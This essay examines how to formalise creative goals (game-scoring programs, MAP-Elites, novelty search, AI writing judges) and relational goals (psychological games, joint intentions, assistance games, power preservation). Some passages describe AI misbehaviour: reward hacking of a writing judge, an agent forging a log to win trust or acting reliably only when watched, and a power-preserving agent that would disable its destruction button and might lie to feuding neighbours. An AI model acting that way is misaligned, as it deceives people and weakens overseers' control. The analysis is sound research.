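A creative goal is one whose standard of success is partly worked out during the pursuit. Someone who sets out to write a good poem, for example, has no fixed test of success and may change their mind while writing about what would make the poem good. A goal invented in play can come with a clear test, as when a child decides to throw every ball in the room into a bin. Researchers have had considerable success in formalising goals like the child's, and much less with creative goals.

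### Games invented in a virtual bedroom

In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks, bins and furniture. Each game had to suit a single player, use only the room and its contents, and include a scoring system. Participants explored the room, described their game in words, and could then play and revise it. The researchers kept the revised versions and recorded 382 stretches of play. Davidson, Gureckis and Lake (2022) had reported early progress with this approach in *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation*.

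The final collection has 98 games. People mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls. The researchers broke the rules of the games into 126 basic patterns, such as "the ball is moving and nobody is holding it". The five most common patterns made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People therefore built their games largely from shared parts but often added something that nobody else used.

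The collection can't show what share of invented games a formal language can express, because the researchers removed some of the hardest cases. They excluded six games that were unclear or underspecified, two that were too complex to model (one of which referred to the experiment's own controls), and games that needed too much subjective interpretation. They argue that requiring a score was a mild restriction, since any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. But that assumes somebody can tell when the goal has been achieved, which is hard when the goal is to write a good poem.

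### A game as a scoring program

Davidson and colleagues first tried to write the games in PDDL, but some rules had no clear counterpart there, so they designed a richer language based on it. In this language, a game is a "reward-producing program", which takes a record of play and returns a score. The program must contain "preferences", which describe the events that count, and a rule for turning them into points. It may also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends.

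In one participant's game, the player throws a ball at a wall and earns a point for catching or touching it on its way back. With the grammar in the study's preprint, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), one can write the game like this:

```
(define (game wall-catch)
  (:domain bedroom)
  (:constraints
    (preference wallThrow
      (exists (?w - wall ?b - ball)
        (then
          (once (agent_holds ?b))
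          (hold-while
            (and (in_motion ?b) (not (agent_holds ?b)))
            (touch ?w ?b))
          (once (or (agent_holds ?b) (touch agent ?b)))))))
  (:scoring (count wallThrow)))
```

"Then" requires the three conditions inside it to follow one another without a gap. A successful throw satisfies them as follows:

| What happens | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|
| The player holds the ball | The first "once" |
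| The ball flies towards the wall | "Hold-while" |
| The ball hits the wall | "Hold-while", including the required contact |
| The ball flies back | "Hold-while" |
| The player catches the ball | The last "once", and the score rises by 1 |

If the ball comes to rest before the player reaches it, the "hold-while" condition fails and the throw scores no points. The program that runs these games works like a reward machine, and the conditions translate into linear temporal logic. But a temporal formula can express only whether the player ever makes such a catch, while the program counts the catches.

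Scoring rules can also combine counts. In one game that the researchers' system generated, the player throws dodgeballs into a bin and places credit cards or CDs in it. The program multiplies the number of balls in the bin by the number of cards and CDs, then by 40, and adds a point for every throw. Three successful throws and two cards score 40 × 3 × 2 + 3 = 243. A third card would add 120 points, but only 40 if the bin held a single ball. A reward function could give the same points if the state recorded the contents of the bin, so the program's advantage here is that it expresses in one line what would take many entries in a table of rewards.

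Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a goal representation should serve both people who give goals to machines and agents that set their own goals, and that reward functions alone seem insufficient for these uses. The 2025 study identifies three useful properties of programs. Their parts can be reused, so replacing "bin" with "bed" turns one throwing game into another. Each part has an explicit meaning. A computer can also run the program on a record of play to detect partial as well as complete success. These properties all make goals easier to invent, explain and vary, but none of them extends the range of behaviour that a goal can rank.

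The researchers translated the games into programs by hand and checked them against the recordings. The 98 programs have 249 components, and at least one participant's play satisfied 226 of them. Of the other 23, the researchers judged 11 to be difficult but possible, and their interpreter didn't cover the remaining 12. In 56 cases, participants satisfied every component of their own game. These results are reasonable evidence that the programs describe real activities, but weaker evidence that they capture everything the inventors meant.

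Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some goals may not translate into a single program. Two listeners may understand the same description differently, and it isn't obvious what program would represent "I want to do well in school". They suggest using a probability distribution over programs, which could represent uncertainty about whether a student means high marks or a good understanding of the subject. It wouldn't represent the goal of a student who hasn't yet decided between the two.

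### Learning what a human game looks like

Many valid programs describe games that nobody would want to play. To generate plausible new ones, the researchers trained a measure of how closely a program resembles a game that a person invented. It calculates 89 features of a game g, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results:

f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. Some features check whether the game uses every object it mentions. Others measure how common its phrasing is among human games, or whether participants ever did what it asks.

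The training data needed bad games as well as good ones. The researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting a random part of the program and growing a random replacement. Training then minimises

−log [ e^f(g) / (e^f(g) + sum of e^f(g′) over the damaged copies g′) ].

With one damaged copy, the fraction in brackets is the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that the human game wins a comparison. With 1,024 copies, a human game that scores 10 points more than each of them has a 96 per cent chance of being picked. No person compared these games, so the training relies on the assumption that the human version is better.

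The researchers also revised the measure by hand, adding features to catch faults they found in damaged games that scored well. So their standard for a good game became more precise as they worked, although the standard they gave the final search was fixed.

### Searching for many good games

A search for the single highest score would have produced little variety, because the measure gives its highest scores to simple ball-throwing games. The researchers instead used MAP-Elites, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible solutions into cells and keeps the best one found in each:

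1. Pick a stored game at random.
2. Change part of it, or swap parts with another stored game.
3. Work out which cell the new game belongs to, and calculate its score.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there.

Here the cells depend on what a player does. A game has one to four preferences, and each belongs to one of nine types, such as throwing a ball into a bin, or to none. That gives 10 + 55 + 220 + 715 = 1,000 combinations, and each may or may not require the player to prepare the room, which makes 2,000 cells. Games are compared only within a cell, so a block-stacking game can be kept even if a throwing game scores higher.

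The search started from random programs, without any human games, and filled all 2,000 cells. Generating the same number of random programs, about 6.1 million, filled only 251 cells. Exactly half of the stored games scored above the median human game. Participants had at some point carried out every part of 76 per cent of the games generated with the feasibility features, compared with 29 per cent of those generated without them.

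### How people rated the games

The human games occupied only 47 cells. The researchers took 30 of them and compared each with the generated game in the same cell, which they called its match. They added 30 "unmatched" games from cells that contained no human example. A hundred new participants each read descriptions of nine games, without knowing where they came from, and rated them from 1 to 5:

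| Quality | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning the environment | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that raters could not distinguish the two groups. The matched games weren't simply copies, since the two games shared more than half of the recorded play that satisfied some part of either in only 7 of the 30 pairs.

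That may be slightly too strong, because raters agreed poorly with one another, which makes real differences hard to detect. They also judged the games from written descriptions without playing them, and GPT-4 had rewritten every description, including those of the human games, which probably removed some differences in style.

The unmatched games did clearly worse on most measures, even though the researchers had excluded the 10 lowest-scoring games from an original 40. In one of them, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every ball that lands in the bin, so the best strategy is never to throw a ball. The language can express this goal, and each half of the game makes sense alone, but a person would be unlikely to combine the two.

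The learned measure predicted some of the ratings. Games with higher scores were rated as easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, but also less creative. Davidson and colleagues attribute the lower creativity ratings to the measure giving typical games higher scores. The link with lower creativity was no longer significant among unmatched games, so higher scores don't necessarily go with lower creativity in every group of games. But a measure learned from what people usually do is a poor guide to what they would find original.

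### Inferring a goal from six shots

If goals are programs, an observer can also try to infer a person's goal by finding the program that best explains their actions. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, tested this in a two-dimensional game similar to Angry Birds. The player chooses the power and angle at which to launch a ball, which may then hit boxes, ride conveyor belts or pass through portals. Participants invented 394 goals, assigned points to different outcomes, and demonstrated each goal with at least six shots. A language model drafted programs to represent the goals, and the researchers corrected them.

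The observer in this test sees the shots and chooses among several goals that people invented for the same level. For each candidate goal, the method does the following:

1. Simulate all 36,000 combinations of power and angle, and use the goal's program to score each one.
2. Give some credit to shots that are close to a high-scoring one, because people often miss narrowly.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that better shots are more likely.
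4. Multiply together the probabilities of the demonstrated shots.

The method chooses the goal with the highest product. If each of six shots is twice as likely under one goal as under another, the combined odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the first. The method did better than chance on every level and with every number of candidate goals from two to eight.

A single shot provides little information, however. On goals the researchers had not used to tune the method, a demonstrated shot was typically about 2.4 times as likely under the correct goal as under random shooting. The method also assumes that people are trying to get the best score, but some may have missed on purpose to show what earns fewer points. Finally, the method only chooses a goal from a list, and coming up with the goal would be much harder because many programs can explain the same six shots.

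Participants also learned about their goals by pursuing them. Before the demonstrations, their ratings of a goal's difficulty were not significantly correlated with how precise a shot it required, but afterwards they were weakly correlated. Participants had definite scoring rules to learn about because the study required goals to be objectively measurable. Davidson and colleagues note that everyday goals often have subjective or fuzzy standards.

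### Searching without a target

One way to approach a goal without a clear standard is to stop aiming at it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed this in 2008 under the name novelty search, which rewards a solution for differing from earlier ones. If x describes what a solution does, and x₁ to xₖ are the k most similar earlier results, then

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [distance(x, x₁) + … + distance(x, xₖ)].

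Their best-known experiment, published in full in 2011, used simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the robots' neural networks and kept the more successful ones. Success meant finishing close to the exit in one version of the experiment and far from where earlier robots had finished in the other.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty |
|---|---|---|
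| Medium | Solved after 56,334 trials on average | Solved after 18,274 trials on average |
| Hard | Solved in 3 of 40 runs | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the exit but are walled off from it. A robot that enters one gets a high score for closeness, and to do better it would first have to move away, which lowers its score. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once several robots have finished there, so the search moves on. When Lehman and Stanley opened an outer wall, letting robots wander away without limit, novelty search lost most of its advantage because there were endless new places to finish that had nothing to do with the exit.

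A common objection is that novelty is itself an objective. This is formally correct, because if the state includes the record of earlier results, novelty is an ordinary reward that an agent can maximise. Lehman and Stanley reply that it specifies no destination, since nothing in the formula refers to the exit. That is also true, but the designers' standard enters through their choice of what to compare. They compared robots by where they finished, which suits a maze. Had they compared how often the robots turned left, the search would have produced new turning habits, and perhaps no robot near the exit. Someone also has to recognise when a robot has reached the exit.

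In poetry, a search for new sequences of letters would produce endless gibberish, while a search for new uses of metaphor might produce something worth reading, but only if the designer could measure that kind of difference. Novelty search can help a writer avoid settling too early on the obvious poem, but the writer would still have to pick out the good ones. MAP-Elites combines variety with a score for quality, so it also needs some way to judge the poems.

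### Trained judges of creative writing

Developers can train a reward model or prompt a judge model to supply that score. How well such judges agree with people depends on whose opinions are used as the standard. Daniel Fein and colleagues (2025) took pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the one with more votes as better. The best general language model they tested agreed with the votes 73 per cent of the time, and judges trained on similar pairs agreed 78 per cent of the time. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality from several sources. Most general models did barely better than chance, but a specially trained one reached 74 per cent.

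Chakrabarty and colleagues then used their judge to choose among different versions of a text. Nine experienced writers preferred its choice 66 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. Such a judge is useful for selecting a draft but much less safe as a training target, because training tends to exploit its mistakes. In creative writing, according to Ruipeng Jia and colleagues (2025), this typically leads to longer texts that include explanations of their own merits.

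Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge compare each text with another that the model had just written, so that the standard rises as the model improves. The score is then relative, but the judge's criteria stay the same. A judge trained on past writing will also tend to favour what readers already like, much as the measure of human-likeness favoured simple throwing games. It may give a low score to a poem that changes its readers' idea of a good poem, and more training data from the same readers wouldn't correct this until their taste had changed.

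### Scores and the values behind them

Even a judge that never made a mistake might change what writers care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. People start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simple and usually numerical version of them, and begin to pursue the simple version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up pursuing the step count, even when their knees hurt. A poet who starts by wanting to say something true may end up writing whatever the judge scores highly.

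Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) defends the clear goals of games as part of their value. Many players adopt the goal of winning only temporarily, for the sake of the struggle, and drop it when the game ends. The inventor of the wall game doesn't think catching a ball matters in itself. The score makes an afternoon more interesting, and it does no harm by leaving out everything else in life. Such a score becomes dangerous when people carry it into work or education, where they can't put it aside and what it leaves out still matters.

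One reply to Nguyen is that people can revise a score as they work. A poet might begin by wanting regular rhymes, find that they make the third verse sound glib, and drop the requirement. Each version of the score could be an ordinary program, even if nobody could have written the last one at the start. Nguyen could accept much of this reply, because he mainly objects to standards that people take from outside and can't adjust to their own lives.

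The reply works less well for scores that many people share. A literary prize or a university ranking can compare thousands of entries only if everyone uses the same standard, so no single writer or student can adjust it. To revise a score, a person must also notice what it leaves out, and someone whose values the score has already replaced may have stopped looking.

Davidson and colleagues' measure of human-likeness had a milder version of this problem. The researchers repeatedly corrected it by examining bad games that it rated highly, but this could reveal only faults they recognised, and a simple throwing game has none. They discovered that the measure favoured less creative games only when they asked people a separate question about creativity, which the measure was not designed to assess.

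## Goals that depend on other people

A relational goal is one whose fulfilment consists partly in other people's attitudes, choices or goals. Examples are having someone's trust, deciding something together, and making up after a quarrel, since one person can't decide alone that two people have reconciled. Finishing a poem is not a relational goal in this sense, because the poet can decide alone that it is finished.

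Planning languages can easily express goals about relations between objects, such as `(on a b)` for one block standing on another, and `(trusts owner robot)` is just as easy to write. But a planner will then accept any action that the model lists as producing trust, which could include forging a delivery log as well as delivering on time. An owner normally wants to trust the robot because it is reliable, so the goal has to specify more about the owner than whether `(trusts owner robot)` is true.

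### Rewards that include another person's reward

One way to bring another person into a goal is to add some of their reward to the agent's own. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, are planning a Saturday, and Ann counts half of Ben's enjoyment as well as her own:

| Plan | Ann's enjoyment | Ben's enjoyment | Ann's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike | 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Film | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |

Ann now prefers the film, although she would enjoy the hike more. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) includes altruism among the motives that ordinary game theory can handle. Each outcome still has a fixed value for each person.

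The calculation becomes circular if each friend also takes pleasure in the other's pleasure. Let x be a person's direct enjoyment and U their total reward, and let Ann and Ben give weights a and b to each other's totals:

U(Ann) = x(Ann) + a·U(Ben) and U(Ben) = x(Ben) + b·U(Ann).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U(Ann) = [x(Ann) + a·x(Ben)] / (1 − ab).

If both weights are ½, the hike is worth 8.7 to Ann and 5.3 to Ben, and the film is worth 10 and 12. If both weights are 1, the equations for the hike require U(Ann) = 7 + U(Ann), which is impossible. If both weights are 2, the equations have a solution, but the film is worth −6 to Ann and the hike −2.7, so more enjoyment makes her worse off. With positive weights, the scheme makes sense only if their product, ab, is less than 1. A designer can avoid the problem by counting only direct enjoyment, but this leaves out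 the pleasure that friends take in each other's happiness.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Ben's trust in Ann depends on his beliefs about her, and a sum of enjoyments leaves those beliefs out. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as on what happens.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty about tipping less than the driver expects. If the passenger has M dollars, tips t and thinks the driver expects τ, the passenger's utility is

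(M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0),

where θ measures sensitivity to guilt. Suppose M is 20, θ is 2 and the driver expects 5. A tip of 5 gives a utility of 15, while tips of 3 and 7 both give 13. If the driver expects only 2, the best tip is 2. Whenever θ is above 1, the passenger tips exactly what the driver expects.

A designer could add the driver's expectation to the state and use an ordinary reward. This is harder when people have expectations about one another's choices, because the expectations and choices then have to be worked out together. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from the 1989 paper. An author submits a proposal, which is equally likely to go to a strict reviewer, who always rejects it, or a persuadable one. The persuadable reviewer gets a payoff of 1 for rejecting the proposal and 6c for accepting it, where c is the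 reviewer's estimate of the probability the author assigns to acceptance. So the persuadable reviewer accepts if c is above 1/6.

In equilibrium, everyone's beliefs are correct and nobody can do better by changing their own choice. If the persuadable reviewer accepts with probability p, then c is p/2, which leaves three equilibria. The author gets 1 + 2c from an acceptance and −8c from a rejection:

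| p | Chance of acceptance | Author's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | −8/9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 |

The author makes no choice after submitting, and the rows differ only in the shared expectations. A confident author has the best chance of acceptance but the lowest payoff, because half the time the strict reviewer gets the proposal and the author is badly disappointed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended PRISM-games, a verification tool, to find such equilibria automatically.

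Some belief-dependent goals leave no consistent set of expectations. *Language-based Games* (2013) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In this version, if Ben is sure that Ann will defect, she is so indignant that she prefers to cooperate. If he thinks there is any chance that she will cooperate, she prefers to defect for certain. Ben therefore cannot have a correct belief about what Ann will do if she acts on her preference. This happens because Ann's payoff changes suddenly when Ben becomes certain. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that an equilibrium always exists if payoffs change continuously with beliefs.

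Psychological games can also describe a quarrel. In an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg take from Matthew Rabin, two people choose separately between the opera and a boxing match. Suppose Ann prefers the opera and Ben the boxing. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 1 and the other gets ½. If they go to different events, both get 0. Each also wants to return kindness for kindness and unkindness for unkindness, so Ann's utility is

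her payoff + k × (her kindness to Ben) × (his kindness to her).

A person's kindness is the payoff they expect to give the other, minus the midpoint between the least and the most they could have given. With k at 2 and Ben at the boxing match, Ann's utility is:

| What Ben expected Ann to do | Ben's kindness | Ann goes to the boxing | Ann goes to the opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come to the boxing | ¼ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
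| Go to the opera | −½ | 0 | 0.5 |

Ben goes to the boxing match in both rows. In the second, he expects this to leave Ann alone at the opera, so she would rather stay away from the match. Ben would rather stay away from the opera for the same reason, and these expectations keep the quarrel going. To make up, they must change what they expect of each other. A reward for being at the same event doesn't require that change, because they might both turn up there by accident.

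Kindness in this model depends partly on options that a person didn't take, and there is evidence that people judge one another this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) cites an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which people rejected the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

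These models represent the effects of trust better than the goal of deserving it. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* also describes a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people gain from appearing generous and not greedy. Bénabou and Tirole multiply this gain by the probability that others see the action, so a good deed that nobody sees does nothing for a person's reputation. An agent with only this motive would have no reason to be reliable when its owner wasn't watching. In theory, requiring correct beliefs in equilibrium rules out lasting deception, but rewarding a robot for its owner's trust during training doesn't guarantee that the owner's beliefs will be correct.

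### Goals that people hold together

Some goals belong to two people jointly. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who proposed the rule for when a single agent should drop a goal, also studied joint goals in *Teamwork* (1991). They contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following the same signs and rules, with a convoy, where drivers are doing something together.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes one driver, here called Ann, leading another, Ben, until he knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If Ann realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives, she must give up the goal of leading him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away. Even if both are considerate, Ann may conclude that Ben now knows the way if he pulls over with engine trouble, and Ben may foresee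 this and be afraid to pull over.

Treating the pair as a single agent doesn't work either. A single agent that finds its goal impossible knows that it should stop, but when Ann discovers this privately, Ben doesn't know. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weaker state for each member of a team. A member has a weak goal if one of these is true:

- The member wants to achieve the goal and doesn't believe that it has been achieved.
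- The member believes that the goal has been achieved and wants both to know it.
- The member believes that the goal is impossible and wants both to know it.

Here "both know it" means mutual belief, in which both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two people have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that the goal is unachieved and that both want to achieve it. They must also mutually believe that both have at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

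This definition implies that neither can drop the goal without trying to tell the other. If Ben recognises his street, he no longer needs to follow Ann, but he must still try to let her know, for example by signalling. Until they settle whether he still needs her, Ann keeps leading even if she suspects that he doesn't. Levesque and colleagues argue that this persistence is rational because Ann can count on Ben to tell her if her effort is pointless, while a team that gave up at the first doubt would break up.

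The definition assumes that the partners can always reach mutual belief. If Ben flashes his lights, he may not know whether Ann saw them, and if she flashes back, she may not know whether he saw her reply. No fixed number of unreliable signals gives them mutual belief, so the designer of a real team has to accept something weaker. Suspicion at any level also destroys mutual belief, and with it the joint commitment, even if Ann merely believes that Ben thinks she is suspicious. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account defines a shared commitment without explaining how to recognise a sincere one.

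Joint persistence is a good account of how people carry out a decision together, but it doesn't cover how they reach one. If an assistant correctly predicts that Ann and Ben would choose the film and books it without asking, they get the outcome they would have chosen but haven't made the decision together. A temporal formula can require both to approve before the booking, but the formula would still hold if Ann got Ben's approval by lying to him. The designer must therefore add conditions on how they reach agreement. In a larger group, even sincere votes may form a cycle and select no option.

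### Serving a goal that the agent does not know

An agent can also have the goal of helping a person achieve a goal that the agent doesn't know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as a game that researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the agent share a reward function R(s, a, g), where s is the state, a is their joint action and g is the person's goal. Only the person knows g, and the agent learns about it from what the person says and does.

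Suppose the courier robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to its owner wanting the parcel in the Office and 40 per cent to the Hall. Delivering to the right room earns a reward of 10, delivering to the wrong room earns 0, and asking the owner first subtracts 1. Going straight to the Office has an expected value of 6, and asking first has a value of 9. The robot should ask unless it assigns one room a probability above 90 per cent. The goal "put the parcel where the owner wants it" is therefore an ordinary reward in a problem where part of the state, the owner's preference, is hidden.

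Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this approach requires a true utility function that the agent can identify. The approach fits a person whose wishes are settled but unstated better than one who works them out along the way. Molinaro and colleagues point out that interactions with AI may shape how people formulate goals. Suppose the Office is hard to reach and the courier could persuade its owner to accept the Hall. Rewarding the courier for meeting the owner's final goal gives it a reason to persuade the owner, while rewarding it for meeting the original goal gives it a reason to ignore a genuine change of mind. The person's reward function alone doesn't determine which changes count, so the designer has to decide.

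### Preserving people's power to reach many goals

Heitzig and Potham propose an agent that preserves people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they have. The agent uses a model of how people would act if they had each of those goals.

They define a goal as a set of states. For each goal g, a person's capability C(g) is the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

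I = log₂ (sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals),

where ζ is a number above 1. They suggest 2. For a single choice among outcomes, ignoring delay, this gives:

| What the person can do | Sum of C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any of four outcomes with certainty | 4 | 2 bits |
| Choose either of two outcomes with certainty | 2 | 1 bit |
| Aim for any of four outcomes, succeeding half the time | 1 | 0 bits |
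| Watch chance pick one of four outcomes | ¼ | −2 bits |

They derive this formula from conditions that a good measure should meet. For instance, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives more power. Power over unrelated choices must add up. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which is why ζ is above 1.

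To combine the power of several people, they use

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while people with 1 and 3 bits score 0.68. If two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. The agent then tries to keep P high over time, with extra weight on avoiding periods of low power and uncertain outcomes.

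Heitzig and Potham analyse some consequences mathematically in small models. The agent would limit a menu to a number of options a person can handle. If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, it would ask for confirmation once. It would make binding commitments so that people could plan around them. For most settings it would let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help.

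Heitzig and Potham warn, without a formal analysis, that the agent might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made them better at reaching their goals. For example, it might tell each of two feuding neighbours that the other has apologised. The resulting peace could help both achieve many things, but it would depend on a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the difference between what people believe about one another and what the agent's model predicts.

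The measure also depends on which goals the designer counts. Suppose the list has one goal for eating each of eight flavours of ice cream and one for reconciling with a brother. Someone who can reach only the ice cream goals has 3 bits of power, and someone who can reach only the reconciliation goal has 0. An agent that follows this measure would therefore give people access to ice cream before it helped brothers reconcile. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals more finely than others can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. As an alternative, they treat every state in the agent's model as a possible goal. But the count then depends on which distinctions the model makes, and a model that represents flavours in detail may not represent forgiveness.

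A second problem is specific to relational goals. People usually want forgiveness that the other person was free to refuse. But if a brother would forgive someone whatever happened, the measure counts that forgiveness as fully within the forgiven person's power. It would count the brother's loss of freedom as a loss of power for him, but it wouldn't assign a lower value to the forgiveness for the person who receives it.

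### Friendship as an outcome to produce

The philosopher Michael Stocker argues that some relationships go wrong when people treat them as outcomes to produce. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), he imagines a patient whose friend Smith comes to visit. The patient is delighted until it becomes clear that Smith came only because he thought it was his duty. In a later paper on friendship (1981), Stocker distinguishes acting out of friendship from acting for the sake of friendship, to bring about more of it.

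A reward that includes the patient's enjoyment has this problem. Suppose a visit increases the patient's enjoyment by 5 and reduces Smith's by 2, while hiring a comedian increases the patient's by 6 and reduces Smith's by 1. If Smith counts both people's enjoyment equally, hiring the comedian scores 5 and visiting scores 3. The designer could correct the ranking by adding a bonus of 4 for visiting in person, but Smith would then visit for the bonus, and the patient wanted Smith to come for the patient's sake.

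A psychological game can represent the patient's disappointment, because the patient's payoff can depend on beliefs about why Smith came, but it can't supply the motive Smith lacked. Stocker's demand concerns motives, and all the goal languages discussed so far rank behaviour. If two motives led to the same behaviour in every possible situation, no ranking of policies could place one motive above the other.

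Peter Railton replied to this kind of argument in 1984. He describes a man who acts out of love for his wife, without calculating the benefits, but who would live differently if he came to think that his way of life did more harm than good. A designer could similarly choose an agent's dispositions for their results without making the agent think about those results whenever it helps a friend. This answers the complaint about constant calculation, but the agent's loyalty still depends on the results.

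Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) makes such conditions central. Pettit argues that friends must help each other in the actual situation and also be disposed to help in a range of situations that may never arise. Someone who helps Ben today but would abandon him if he lost his money isn't much of a friend, even if Ben stays rich for life. Respect has the same structure. A master who lets a servant do as they like, but would interfere if his mood changed, doesn't respect the servant's freedom.

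This demand conflicts with the usual way of comparing rewards. If Ben never loses his money, the loyal friend and the disloyal one tie under any reward that counts only from the start, like two policies that differ only in a room the agent never enters. Ignoring the difference seemed reasonable there, but Pettit gives a reason to care about such differences. A designer can express them by comparing returns from every state, including the one in which Ben is poor, or by assigning a number directly to each policy. The formal goals in this section cover different parts of the demand:

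| Formal goal | What it requires in situations that don't arise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward including another's reward | Nothing, if returns count only from the start | Loyalty when helping someone else would do more good |
| Psychological game | Nothing directly, but payoffs may depend on what people believe others would do | A reason to be loyal when nobody would know |
| Joint persistent goal | Telling the partner if the goal turns out to be impossible | Concern for the partner outside the shared goal |
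| Assistance game | Serving other goals that the person might have had | A friend's own reasons for helping |
| Preserving power | Keeping open options that the person never uses | Keeping them open when closing them would help a less powerful person |

The assistance game comes closest to Pettit's account of respect. Before the agent knows the person's goal, its expected reward depends on how well it would serve every goal it considers possible. A policy that would obey the person only if they wanted the Office therefore has a lower expected reward than one that would also obey if they wanted the Hall. An agent that preserves the person's power also protects options they don't use, but the agent decides when to restrict those options, as with the button that destroys it. Binding commitments by the agent would make the person's options depend less on its judgement.

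Pettit doesn't require friends to help in every situation. Ben can remain a good friend even if he would turn Ann in for murder. A designer therefore has to specify which situations count and how much each one matters, and friends may disagree about this or never have thought about it. The result is also hard to check. An owner can test a robot in staged emergencies, but if Ann faked a bankruptcy to find out whether Ben would stand by her, the test could damage the friendship.
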